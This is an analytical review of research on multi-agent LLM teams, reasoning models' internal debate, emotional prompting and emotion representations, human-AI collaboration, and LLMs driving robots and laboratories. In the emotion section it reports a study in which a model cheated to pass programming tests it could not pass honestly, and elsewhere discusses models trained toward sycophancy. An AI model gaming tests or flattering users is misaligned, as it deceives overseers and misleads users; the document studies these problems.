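In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues examined records of teams at work and catalogued 14 kinds of failure in three groups: badly specified tasks and roles, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the result. People who applied the catalogue agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Developers can use the catalogue to look for problems, but it doesn't show how often a single agent would have failed at the same tasks. A single agent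 can also misunderstand its instructions or fail to check its work.

Kim and colleagues built on this catalogue and found that coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones. Hybrid teams have the most channels of communication, which apparently gives them the most opportunities for such failures.

Stanford's *CooperBench* (2026) gives two coding agents different features to add to the same software. Each feature can be built separately, but the two may clash if the agents don't coordinate. On average, pairs succeeded about 30% less often than a single agent assigned both features. The researchers call this the "curse of coordination". They found that agents sent vague or badly timed messages, broke their commitments and made wrong assumptions about what their partners were doing.

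This is a harder test of cooperation than the finance questions, because the two pieces of work have to fit together. Its result agrees with the small losses on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers also suggest that agents need the same abilities to work with people as with one another. If so, progress on teamwork would also help agents work with people, a benefit that comparisons with a single agent don't measure.

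### Debate inside one model

A conversation within a single model avoids most of these problems, since every voice can read everything that came before. Evans and Agüera y Arcas base their claim that reasoning models debate with themselves on a study they worked on, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). In it, DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, solved 8,262 problems, and a separate model looked for signs of conversation in their written reasoning. After controlling for the length of the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same size without the reasoning training, to ask itself a question and then answer it, and 21 points more likely to switch to another point of view.

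To test whether this was only a matter of style, the researchers used a tool that separates a network's internal activity into thousands of patterns, and picked one that tends to appear with words like "Oh!" in conversation. They strengthened this pattern in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 while it played Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the pattern instead lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

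The intervention shows that something tied to this pattern affects reasoning, though it may not be conversation itself. Strengthening other, randomly chosen conversational patterns helped by only about four percentage points more than strengthening random patterns unrelated to conversation. Strengthening the "Oh!" pattern also made the model compare its result with the target nearly six more times per puzzle. Catching mistakes more often will improve a model's performance at Countdown, whether or not its reasoning reads like an argument between two people.

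Kim, Lai and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown. They rewarded correct answers and correct formatting, but not conversation. The model's accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and its reasoning increasingly included self-questioning and internal disagreement. By the middle of training, the reasoning had two distinct voices that used "we" to refer to themselves.

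In another experiment, they first trained models to imitate either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems correctly, then applied the same reinforcement learning to both. After 40 steps, the model trained on dialogues reached 38% accuracy and the one trained on monologues reached 28%. With a second small model, the accuracies were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. Training on Countdown dialogues also helped a model learn faster on an unrelated task, spotting false political headlines.

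These controls are the study's best evidence, because both groups saw correct solutions to the same problems and only the form differed. But the first model caught up without dialogue training and developed conversational habits on its own, so the dialogues sped up its learning without raising the level it could reach. The researchers acknowledge that they used small models and simple tasks.

Supporters of agent societies can argue from these results that reasoning improves when different viewpoints challenge one another, even inside a machine, and that developers should therefore design better societies. Supporters of scaling can answer that nobody had to design the society inside the model. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the internal voices exchange information without loss, but they share all their weights and probably make many of the same mistakes. Separate agents have an advantage when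 they can gather different information at the same time, which voices inside one model can't do.

The effect of training separate agents to cooperate is less certain. Kim, Gu and colleagues used existing models without further training and gave them all the same general instructions, so the agents in their teams had never practised together. If rewarding correct answers can teach one model to argue usefully with itself, rewarding a whole team might teach its members when a message is worth sending. A fair test would give a single agent as much extra training as the team, and as many tokens for each task.

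## Experiments on emotion and human-AI relationships

The teams in those experiments consisted entirely of software. Affective AI involves people, but most of its experiments only add an emotional sentence to a prompt or adjust a pattern inside a model, and those that study relationships usually last a few weeks at most.

### Emotional prompts

In 2023, a popular tip for getting better answers from a chatbot was to add "This is very important to my career" to the request. The phrase comes from *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced 11 such phrases based on psychological theories of motivation. The researchers tested six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on 24 fairly simple tasks and 21 harder ones from a collection called BIG-Bench. They reported relative improvements of 8% on the simple tasks and 115%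 on BIG-Bench.

Their average scores across the six models rose much less. On BIG-Bench, 0 matches random guessing and 100 matches a human expert.

| Test | Ordinary prompt | Average of the emotional phrases | Best emotional phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks, no worked examples | 51.7 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
| Simple tasks, five worked examples | 48.0 | 50.0 | 52.4 |
| BIG-Bench | 10.2 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

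The last column is misleading because Li and colleagues picked the best phrase after seeing the results. If none of the 11 phrases had any effect and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best one would still come out about 3 points ahead on average. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, fell from 80.8 to 79.0 with the average phrase on the simple tasks without examples, but improved by 2 points when the prompt included examples.

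Percentages are also a poor measure when scores start near zero. Llama 2's BIG-Bench score rose from 0.06 to 1.56 with the average phrase, which is 26 times as high but still close to guessing. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) recalculated the average gain on BIG-Bench as 4.42% rather than 115%.

They then tried the phrases on GPT-3.5 and five newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, using 750 reasoning questions they had checked by hand. Accuracy rose by 1%, which wasn't statistically significant. But they also found no benefit from asking the models to "think step by step", which had helped a lot in earlier studies. Newer models often reason this way without being asked, which may explain part of that result, but GPT-3.5 often doesn't, and it didn't benefit either.

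Li and colleagues also had 106 people judge GPT-4's answers to open-ended requests, and the ratings were 10.9% higher on average when the requests included the emotional phrases. Vaugrante and colleagues didn't test this. The higher ratings may reflect a real improvement in writing, but people can also rate an answer highly because they like its tone.

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how expressing a feeling in a prompt affects accuracy. They put a short sentence conveying happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. Accuracy barely changed in most cases. On school mathematics problems, where they reported results for four models, the largest gain was about 0.5 points and the largest loss 1.8. Paraphrasing the question lowered scores more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points. The models already solved about 95% of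 the original problems, so they had little room to improve.

Stronger wording made little difference on medical questions either. Results varied more on questions about social situations, but the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a small network to choose one of the six emotions for each question, based on which sentences had led to correct answers in training. On all five benchmarks, it did at least as well as the average fixed emotion, with modest gains. They didn't compare it with a network that chooses among six neutral sentences. Any change in wording can alter which questions a model gets right, so such a network might get similar gains without emotion.

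### Emotional signals inside the model

Besides describing an emotion in a prompt, researchers can look for emotion-like patterns in a network's internal activity and change them directly. This is closer to what Sutskever had in mind when he compared emotions to a value function.

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back into the model and identified the pattern of activity characteristic of each emotion. They then gave the model programming tasks whose tests it couldn't pass honestly. The pattern for "desperate" grew stronger after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once a cheat passed the tests.

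Strengthening that pattern artificially made cheating more common, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it less common. This is good evidence that the patterns influence behaviour and don't just accompany it. Anthropic says that none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

The experiment couldn't show a gain in ability because the tasks had no honest solution. Anthropic found that the patterns mostly represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, which may be a story character's, so they don't work much like a lasting mood. They come largely from pretraining, since a model has to represent anger to predict what an angry customer will write. If the patterns prove useful, scaling would be partly responsible.

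Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, tested whether emotion affects a model's ability. They adjusted an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, along three scales that psychologists use to describe emotion: pleasantness, intensity and feeling of control. They tested reasoning, writing, safety and a simple agent, and report that some settings improved both capability and safety, though more of an emotion wasn't always better. But they calculated the gains by comparing the best setting with a neutral one, so their results have the same problem as Li and colleagues' best phrase. A fairer test would choose the setting on one set of questions and measure it on another.

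*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) uses the same three scales but keeps the agent's mood outside the model, as three numbers that software updates after each turn of a conversation. This could make a character more consistent. The paper analyses how the mood changes during hostile and friendlier exchanges, but doesn't measure how well the agent solves problems.

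*Emotion2Skill* (Lin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest claim that an emotional signal improves performance. Its agents choose from a library of written procedures, called skills, at each step. Agents usually base this choice on the task and the history so far. Lin and colleagues also measure 27 emotion patterns inside the model just before it responds. A small network turns these measurements into one of 12 descriptions of the model's state, with a confidence score. The software adds both to the prompt unless the confidence is too low.

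The system uses the same measurements to improve its skills. If the emotion patterns change unusually sharply between two steps, it marks that point in the record, and the model refers to the marked points when it rewrites poorly performing skills. This addresses the problem Sutskever described, in which a system gets no feedback until the end of a long task.

With Qwen3-8B, the agent completed about 53% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, compared with 47.4% for the best of seven rival methods. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with 30.2%. The ALFWorld gain is large relative to the 0.9-point uncertainty in the rival's score, but the WebShop gain is smaller than the 3.8-point uncertainty there. Lin and colleagues also report gains with a 14-billion-parameter model and say the same emotion patterns transferred to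 mathematics and programming problems.

The agent therefore got more done with the same underlying model, but it's less certain that emotion was the reason. The small network learned which internal states had accompanied successful skill choices in earlier attempts, so it may be detecting uncertainty or confusion, with emotion words as convenient labels. Lin and colleagues say their controls support the value of emotion signals that match the context. A stricter control would give the same network 27 internal patterns unrelated to emotion, chosen to predict success in training as well as the emotion patterns do.

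### Tests of reading people

Language models do very well on written tests of emotional understanding. Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro (2025) gave six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The tests describe a situation and ask, for example, what someone probably feels or how best to calm a colleague. The models averaged 81%, while people in the studies that validated the tests averaged 56%.

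*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. In a typical test, a character puts an object in one place, someone moves it while she is away, and the test-taker must say where she will look for it. Michal Kosinski (2024) wrote 40 such tasks. To pass one, a model had to answer 16 questions correctly, including some about versions of the story in which the character knows the truth. The oldest and smallest models passed none of the tasks. GPT-3.5 passed 20%, and GPT-4 passed 75%, about the level of a six-year-old.

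OpenAI has disclosed no special emotional or social design behind this improvement. Results from EQ-Bench, a test Samuel Paech published in 2023, support the same interpretation. The test asks models to rate the intensity of characters' emotions in a dialogue, and scores on it had a correlation of 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Emotional understanding may grow along with general ability, or the test may mostly measure general ability. In either case, there is little sign of a separate skill that scaling fails to improve.

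These scores don't prove that the understanding is robust. Tomer Ullman (2023) showed that small changes to a story, such as making a container transparent, could mislead GPT-3.5. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on hints, false beliefs and misdirection, but had trouble recognising a faux pas. Their follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 could work out what the speaker probably didn't know, but was reluctant to commit to an answer.

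The tests are also easier than real life because someone has already noticed the relevant details and written them down, whereas a tutor or carer has to pick them out of a voice, a face and a long conversation. *Emotion is not External Knowledge* (Tang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) addresses one part of this problem. Suppose a user mentions a bereavement, then asks about travel plans. The paper's method finds the parts of a model that attend to emotional cues and makes the model give more weight to the words those parts have already picked out. This needs no new training and no body, so it would be another case of bringing out an ability the model already has.

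### Living with a chatbot

The largest experiment on how chatbots affect their users' wellbeing comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to a more expressive one. Participants were also assigned to have personal conversations, discuss impersonal topics or talk about whatever they liked.

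The voice versions at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who had open-ended ones. People who used the chatbot more each day, whichever version they had, tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and spend less time with other people.

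The researchers set only a daily minimum for chatbot use, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without one. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, did compare chatbot use with other activities. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and watching online videos didn't have the same effect. The benefit was short-term, and the two studies are compatible if a conversation helps in the moment but heavy use over weeks does not.

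Neither trial tested whether the relationship improved the AI. The researchers measured loneliness, dependence and social contact, and didn't train the chatbot on what happened. To find out whether lasting relationships provide better training data, developers could train one copy of a model on months of conversations with the same people and another on an equal number of conversations with strangers. They could then compare how new users fared after getting advice from one copy or the other.

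### Do people and AI work better together?

If relationships matter for capability, people and AI working together should achieve things that neither could alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They measured effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 means one group's average was half a standard deviation higher than the other's.

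| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People did much better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations did worse than the better of the two on decisions, such as judging whether a review is fake, and did significantly better on creating content, although only about a tenth of the results came from tasks of that kind.

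People often can't tell when to trust an AI that is better than they are. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, a person is right 70% of the time, and the person overrules the AI on a random 20% of questions. Together they are right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of the time. To beat the AI, the person has to overrule it mainly when it is wrong.

Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies from January 2020 to June 2023, many of which involved simple classifiers rather than conversational assistants. As models improve, more tasks will fall into the last row of the table, unless people and systems get better at dividing the work. The experiments weren't about emotional relationships, but they provide a suitable standard for affective systems. An affective system should outperform both the person and the model working alone, as well as an equally capable assistant without the emotional features.

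In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025), Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann studied which people work best with AI. They analysed data from 667 people who had answered questions alone and with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Their statistical model separated skill at solving problems from skill at working with AI, adjusting for question difficulty. They found that the two abilities were distinct. People who were better at working out and adapting to someone else's perspective did better with the AI but no better alone.

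The AI's replies were also better at moments when a person showed more perspective-taking. An obvious explanation is that people write clearer requests when they think about what the chatbot doesn't know. This gives some support to Woolley's claim that social skill helps groups, in this case a group that includes a machine. But the study measured the person's skill, and it doesn't show that the AI needs emotions or that the person needs to feel attached to it. It also can't show that training people in perspective-taking would improve their results, because it measured existing differences between people.

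### When warmth costs accuracy

Making a model friendlier can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote the replies in real chatbot conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

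Errors rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase varied with what the user's message contained:

| User's message | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| Question with a false belief | 11 points |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

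These figures come from several separate analyses, so small differences between the rows don't mean much. The article's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the averages in its results.

The controls are strong. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, and those models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. The warm models also gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only slightly, to 7.0 points. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

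The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. So the training mostly preserved knowledge and reasoning but changed what the models said when a correct answer might disappoint someone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, and that models learn the two habits together. Better training might separate them, but developers would have to test for the problem, since standard benchmarks mostly don't detect it.

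### Why approval is a poor teacher

Rewarding approval can produce flattery more directly than the training Ibrahim and colleagues used, which never rewarded models for pleasing anyone. Suppose a user holds a false belief, and 80% of users approve of a reply that agrees with them, while 60% approve of a polite correction. If the reward is 1 for approval and 0 otherwise, agreeing earns 0.8 on average and correcting earns 0.6, so training will make agreement more common. If a fact-checker catches 10% of false replies and deducts 1 point for each, agreeing still earns 0.7. In this example, the checker would have to catch more than 20% of false replies for correcting to earn the higher average reward.

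This problem gets worse when the user doesn't know enough to judge the answer, which is often why they asked. The thumbs-up then measures whether the reply was pleasant and sounded convincing. Someone who asks about a lump on their arm may give a thumbs-up to a reassuring answer and never report that it was wrong.

The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows the same weakness outside an experiment. Before the launch, the update did well in automated tests, and users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals. Approval had therefore misled the company both in training the model and in deciding to release it.

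*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel and Liang, 2026), a preprint by two high-school students, reports a similar trade-off for prompts. Encouraging and joyful wording made answers more accurate and less toxic but also more sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user). The accuracy gain conflicts with the larger study by Zhao and colleagues, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

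Silver and Sutton's proposal to learn from results instead of ratings would avoid some of this, because flattery can raise a user's ratings more easily than it can improve their later health. But their design also uses the user's satisfaction to correct the system's goals, so it would need a safeguard against the same problem.

### Did any system become more capable?

*Emotion2Skill* is the only one of these experiments with good evidence that an emotion-related signal improved a system's performance on standard tasks. The gain was limited to small models in simulated settings, and it came from organising existing ability better, since the signal helped an unchanged model choose among procedures it could already follow. The method is closer to the harness that improved GPT-6 Astra's scores than to a new source of general intelligence.

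The effect could be more general if it survived both the control with patterns unrelated to emotion and a comparison in which the rival agent gets the same number of practice episodes to train its own method of choosing skills. If the agent with the emotion signal still outperformed the rival agent when both used a much stronger model, developers would have a reason to build on the signal. A strong model may gain less, because it can already detect in its written reasoning that a plan isn't working.

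## Reports of language models running robots, vehicles and laboratories

Connecting a model to a machine may let the model do more without making it more capable, like the harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's scores. Most of the evidence comes from case reports, usually written by the organisation that built the model, the robot or the laboratory.

### How a model controls a robot

A language model produces text, which must be converted into movement to control a robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) compared, for Anthropic, several ways of doing this, mostly on simulated robots. At the lowest level, the model sets the force of each motor or the next small movement of an arm. It can also write control code that does this, or train a small controller by reinforcement learning.

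At a higher level, the model calls ready-made skills as tools. For example, it tells a four-legged robot to walk forward at a certain speed, and a separate trained controller works out the leg movements. It can also do the planning while a vision-language-action model proposes each arm movement, which the language model then accepts, changes or replaces.

| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct commands | Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | The best model completed 5.5% of tasks, and several completed none |
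| Control code | Balancing a four-legged robot | The best models kept it upright for nearly two seconds |
| Ready-made walking skill | Eleven navigation tasks | The best model scored 54 out of 100 |
| Planning above a vision-language-action model | Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | Every model did far better than with direct commands |

Direct control of a legged robot takes about 83 corrections a second, and current models make 0.2 to 0.4, at least 200 times too few. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the model worked, so their results for direct control, though weak, are a best case.

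The result in the last row of the table depends on the task. On familiar tasks, every language model made the vision-language-action model perform worse than it did alone by replacing good movements with bad ones, a mistake people also make when they overrule a better AI. But on three new tasks that the vision-language-action model couldn't complete, some of the language models succeeded some of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so fairly often. A general model may therefore be most useful when the robot encounters something outside its training.

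Simple aids helped more than extra reasoning did. Mythos Preview's success with the arm on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it had a tool for pointing at an object and reading its distance. A compass improved navigation for every model. Longer reasoning made little difference to most results, though it helped Mythos Preview navigate.

In Berman and colleagues' tests, the overall score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview, which they describe as progress by general chat models with no robotics training. That fits the case for scaling. Their few runs on a real robot were less encouraging. Grok 4.1 Fast headed for a glass door because it had seen the target table reflected there, and no model could steer the robot around a loop of office corridors.

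### A robot dog

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams that spent a day trying to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet.

The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, Claude's team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed wrong information it found online, gave up on the easiest way to connect, and needed a hint from the organisers. But the team without Claude was faster at writing a control program and at tracking the robot's position. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball on its own.

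There were only two teams, so the result could partly reflect who was on each. Anthropic also notes that its staff use Claude every day, so losing it may have slowed the second team more than it would slow other people.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. Ten months earlier, Opus 4.1 couldn't connect to the robot by itself.

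That comparison covered software tasks, such as reading a camera feed and tracking the robot's position, which are close to what language models already do well. Opus 4.7 still couldn't knock the ball back to the starting point, because that requires noticing how the ball has drifted and correcting the next push. Ilie and colleagues say the improvement came from general scaling, without a concerted effort on robotics. If so, it is an example of digital skill extending to a new domain, but not to the physical work in that domain.

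### A household robot

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real settings, had six models use a wheeled robot to deliver butter in an office (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025, *Butter-Bench*). The robot could already map a building and avoid obstacles, so the models only had to choose where to go, take photographs and exchange messages with people. Each model tried each task five times. For comparison, three people operated the same robot through a web page without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

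| Task | Average of the six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 27% | 100% |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, and the people averaged 95%. The models did worst when they had to notice something about a person. Grok 4 told the user that the butter had arrived, then returned to its charger six seconds later. Written tests of social understanding don't require a model to notice such things.

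Sharrock and colleagues also tested a version of Gemini that Google had trained further for robotics. It scored 27%, and they concluded that this kind of training doesn't improve practical intelligence. That evidence is weak, because each model had 30 attempts, so the gap between 27% and 40% is four successes, or about one standard error. It is also unclear whether Google built the robotics version from Gemini 2.5 Pro. All six models date from 2025, and Berman and colleagues found clear gains in navigation since then, so current models would probably do better.

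### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

Laboratories suit language models better than kitchens do, because lab robots work in fixed positions and follow written protocols. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins in a mixture of cell contents, without living cells.

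GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, each holding a different mixture or a repeat of one. Software rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots mixed the ingredients, left them for about 20 hours and measured how much of a glowing test protein each well had produced. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round. The robots tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best one made protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 in the best earlier study, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

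GPT-5 seems to have contributed useful chemistry. Before it saw the earlier study, it suggested in its notes several of the ingredients that had made that study's recipe cheap. But after the third round, Ginkgo's staff also improved the cell extract and changed the DNA. They gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the earlier study, and the biggest improvement came in the next round.

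The price can be split into two parts:

cost per gram = cost per litre of mixture ÷ grams of protein per litre

The earlier recipe cost $1,676 a litre, and the new one costs about $1,280, or 23% less. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the earlier cost, and according to the paper's methods, every mixture in the project contained the same reduced amount of both. Ginkgo's staff wrote the protocols, so people seem to be responsible for most of the saving per litre. GPT-5 deserves more credit for the higher yield, though better extract probably helped with that too.

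OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one system, and that people had to oversee the work. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best recipes on 12 other proteins, a standard test detected only six. The study lacks a control in which an ordinary optimisation program chose the mixtures, with the same robots and the same number of wells. Without it, nobody can tell how much the language model added to what automation would have achieved alone.

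A later project paired GPT-5.4 with an automated chemistry laboratory run by the company Molecule.one. According to R&D World, human chemists repeated representative reactions by hand to confirm the results. This is a useful check on the robots, but it doesn't provide the missing control.

### The A-Lab dispute

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays. Its recipes came from machine-learning models trained on published syntheses, not from a chatbot. The original paper claimed that the lab made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, which seemed to show that robots could discover materials with little human help.

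X-rays scatter from a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software compared the patterns with predictions. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed all the claimed products, including two more the Berkeley team made with human help, and concluded that none was new. In about two thirds of the cases, they thought the A-Lab had probably made a known material. The prediction had two elements in separate, regular positions, while in the known material they share positions at random, and X-rays sometimes can't distinguish the two arrangements.

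According to Chemistry World, Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that a person could analyse the samples better but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later explained in an *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and called four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

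The correction settles the novelty claim in the critics' favour, but some disagreement remains because the corrected paper still counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. In an interview with Helix (2026), Savitzky blamed many errors in the field on the push to work faster.

### Experiments as a source of data

Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a co-author of the A-Lab paper, later founded Periodic Labs with Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI. The company argues that new text is in short supply, while a laboratory can produce measurements that exist nowhere else, including results from the failed experiments that scientists rarely publish. Experiments also provide a reward for reinforcement learning that depends on whether a recipe works, whereas a model can persuade a human rater that a bad recipe will work.

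This is an attractive answer to the problem of flattery, and close to what Silver and Sutton want, but the A-Lab shows that the result still needs interpreting. The X-ray patterns were real, but the software misinterpreted some of them. A model trained on those interpretations would have learned to make the software report success.

The A-Lab's record also suggests how much experiments add to published knowledge. Of its 36 confirmed successes, 30 came from recipes based on the literature. Physical feedback added the other six, through a program that learned from failed attempts which reactions to avoid. *The Precursor Genome* has since reported 1,035 reactions recorded with the A-Lab, with full details of each, which is the kind of dataset the argument requires.

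None of this shows that a laboratory makes a general model more capable. Smith and colleagues returned results to GPT-5 as files, and they say only that the project produced enough data to support reinforcement learning. To test whether a laboratory does help, developers could train one copy of a model on laboratory results and another on the same amount of published chemistry, then compare how well they predict reactions that are new to both. Tests in unrelated subjects would show whether any benefit extended beyond chemistry.

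### Waiting for matter

Software agents can make thousands of attempts at once, each of which may take seconds, while physical trials take as long as the material or the machine requires.

| Work | One trial | Trials | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 with the robot dog, five tasks | 12 minutes | 3 | Under an hour |
| A-Lab | 4 hours of heating, plus mixing and cooling | 353 recipes | 17 days |
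| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | About 20 hours | 29,527 mixtures | 6 months |

AlphaProof generated a hundred million proofs while it learned. Testing a hundred million mixtures at Ginkgo's pace would take about 1,700 years, and testing as many recipes at the A-Lab's pace would take about 13,000 years. A laboratory can therefore supply only a small fraction of the feedback that mathematics can, unless developers build a great many laboratories or a model learns much more from each result.

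The reaction itself caused little of the delay at Ginkgo. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, and the reaction took only 20 hours of each round. Preparing ingredients, changing the process and waiting for the robots probably took up much of the rest. If everything except the reaction were instant, a round could be about 24 times faster. More wells would allow more mixtures per round, but GPT-5 could still get results only about once a day.

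The wells in the 480 plates hold about 3.7 litres of mixture, which would cost only roughly $6,000 at the earlier recipe's price, excluding plates, machines and staff. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, who sells automated laboratories, says automation lets laboratories spend 90% of their money on ingredients instead of 95% on people, space and equipment, and so get ten times more data per dollar, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*. This project probably didn't reach that 90%, since more than 40 of Kelly's colleagues are authors of the GPT-5 preprint.

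### Cars and humanoids at work

Driverless cars have the longest record of any robots that work among the public. Waymo's figure of 200 million miles is its own count, but its crashes are easier to check because it must report them to the US road safety regulator. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, estimated that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re, which is more independent although Waymo helped to write it, found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

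Crash rates don't show how often people helped the cars. In 2023, *The New York Times* reported that staff at Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi business, assisted its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive said the cars had remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Both figures could be true, because a car averaging 15 miles an hour covers 2.5 to 5 miles in 10 to 20 minutes, and help lasting 12 to 48 seconds each time would fit both. A company can therefore make the same operation sound nearly autonomous or heavily supervised by choosing which figure to publish.

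Humanoid robots have done much less work. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina over about 1,250 hours, helping to build 30,000 cars. That is about 72 parts an hour at a single repetitive task. Earlier that year, while Figure was describing a fleet of robots at the plant, a BMW spokesperson told *Fortune* that one robot was working there at a time. Agility Robotics reported that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. These counts are evidence that the machines can repeat a job for months, but they don't include the number of failed attempts.

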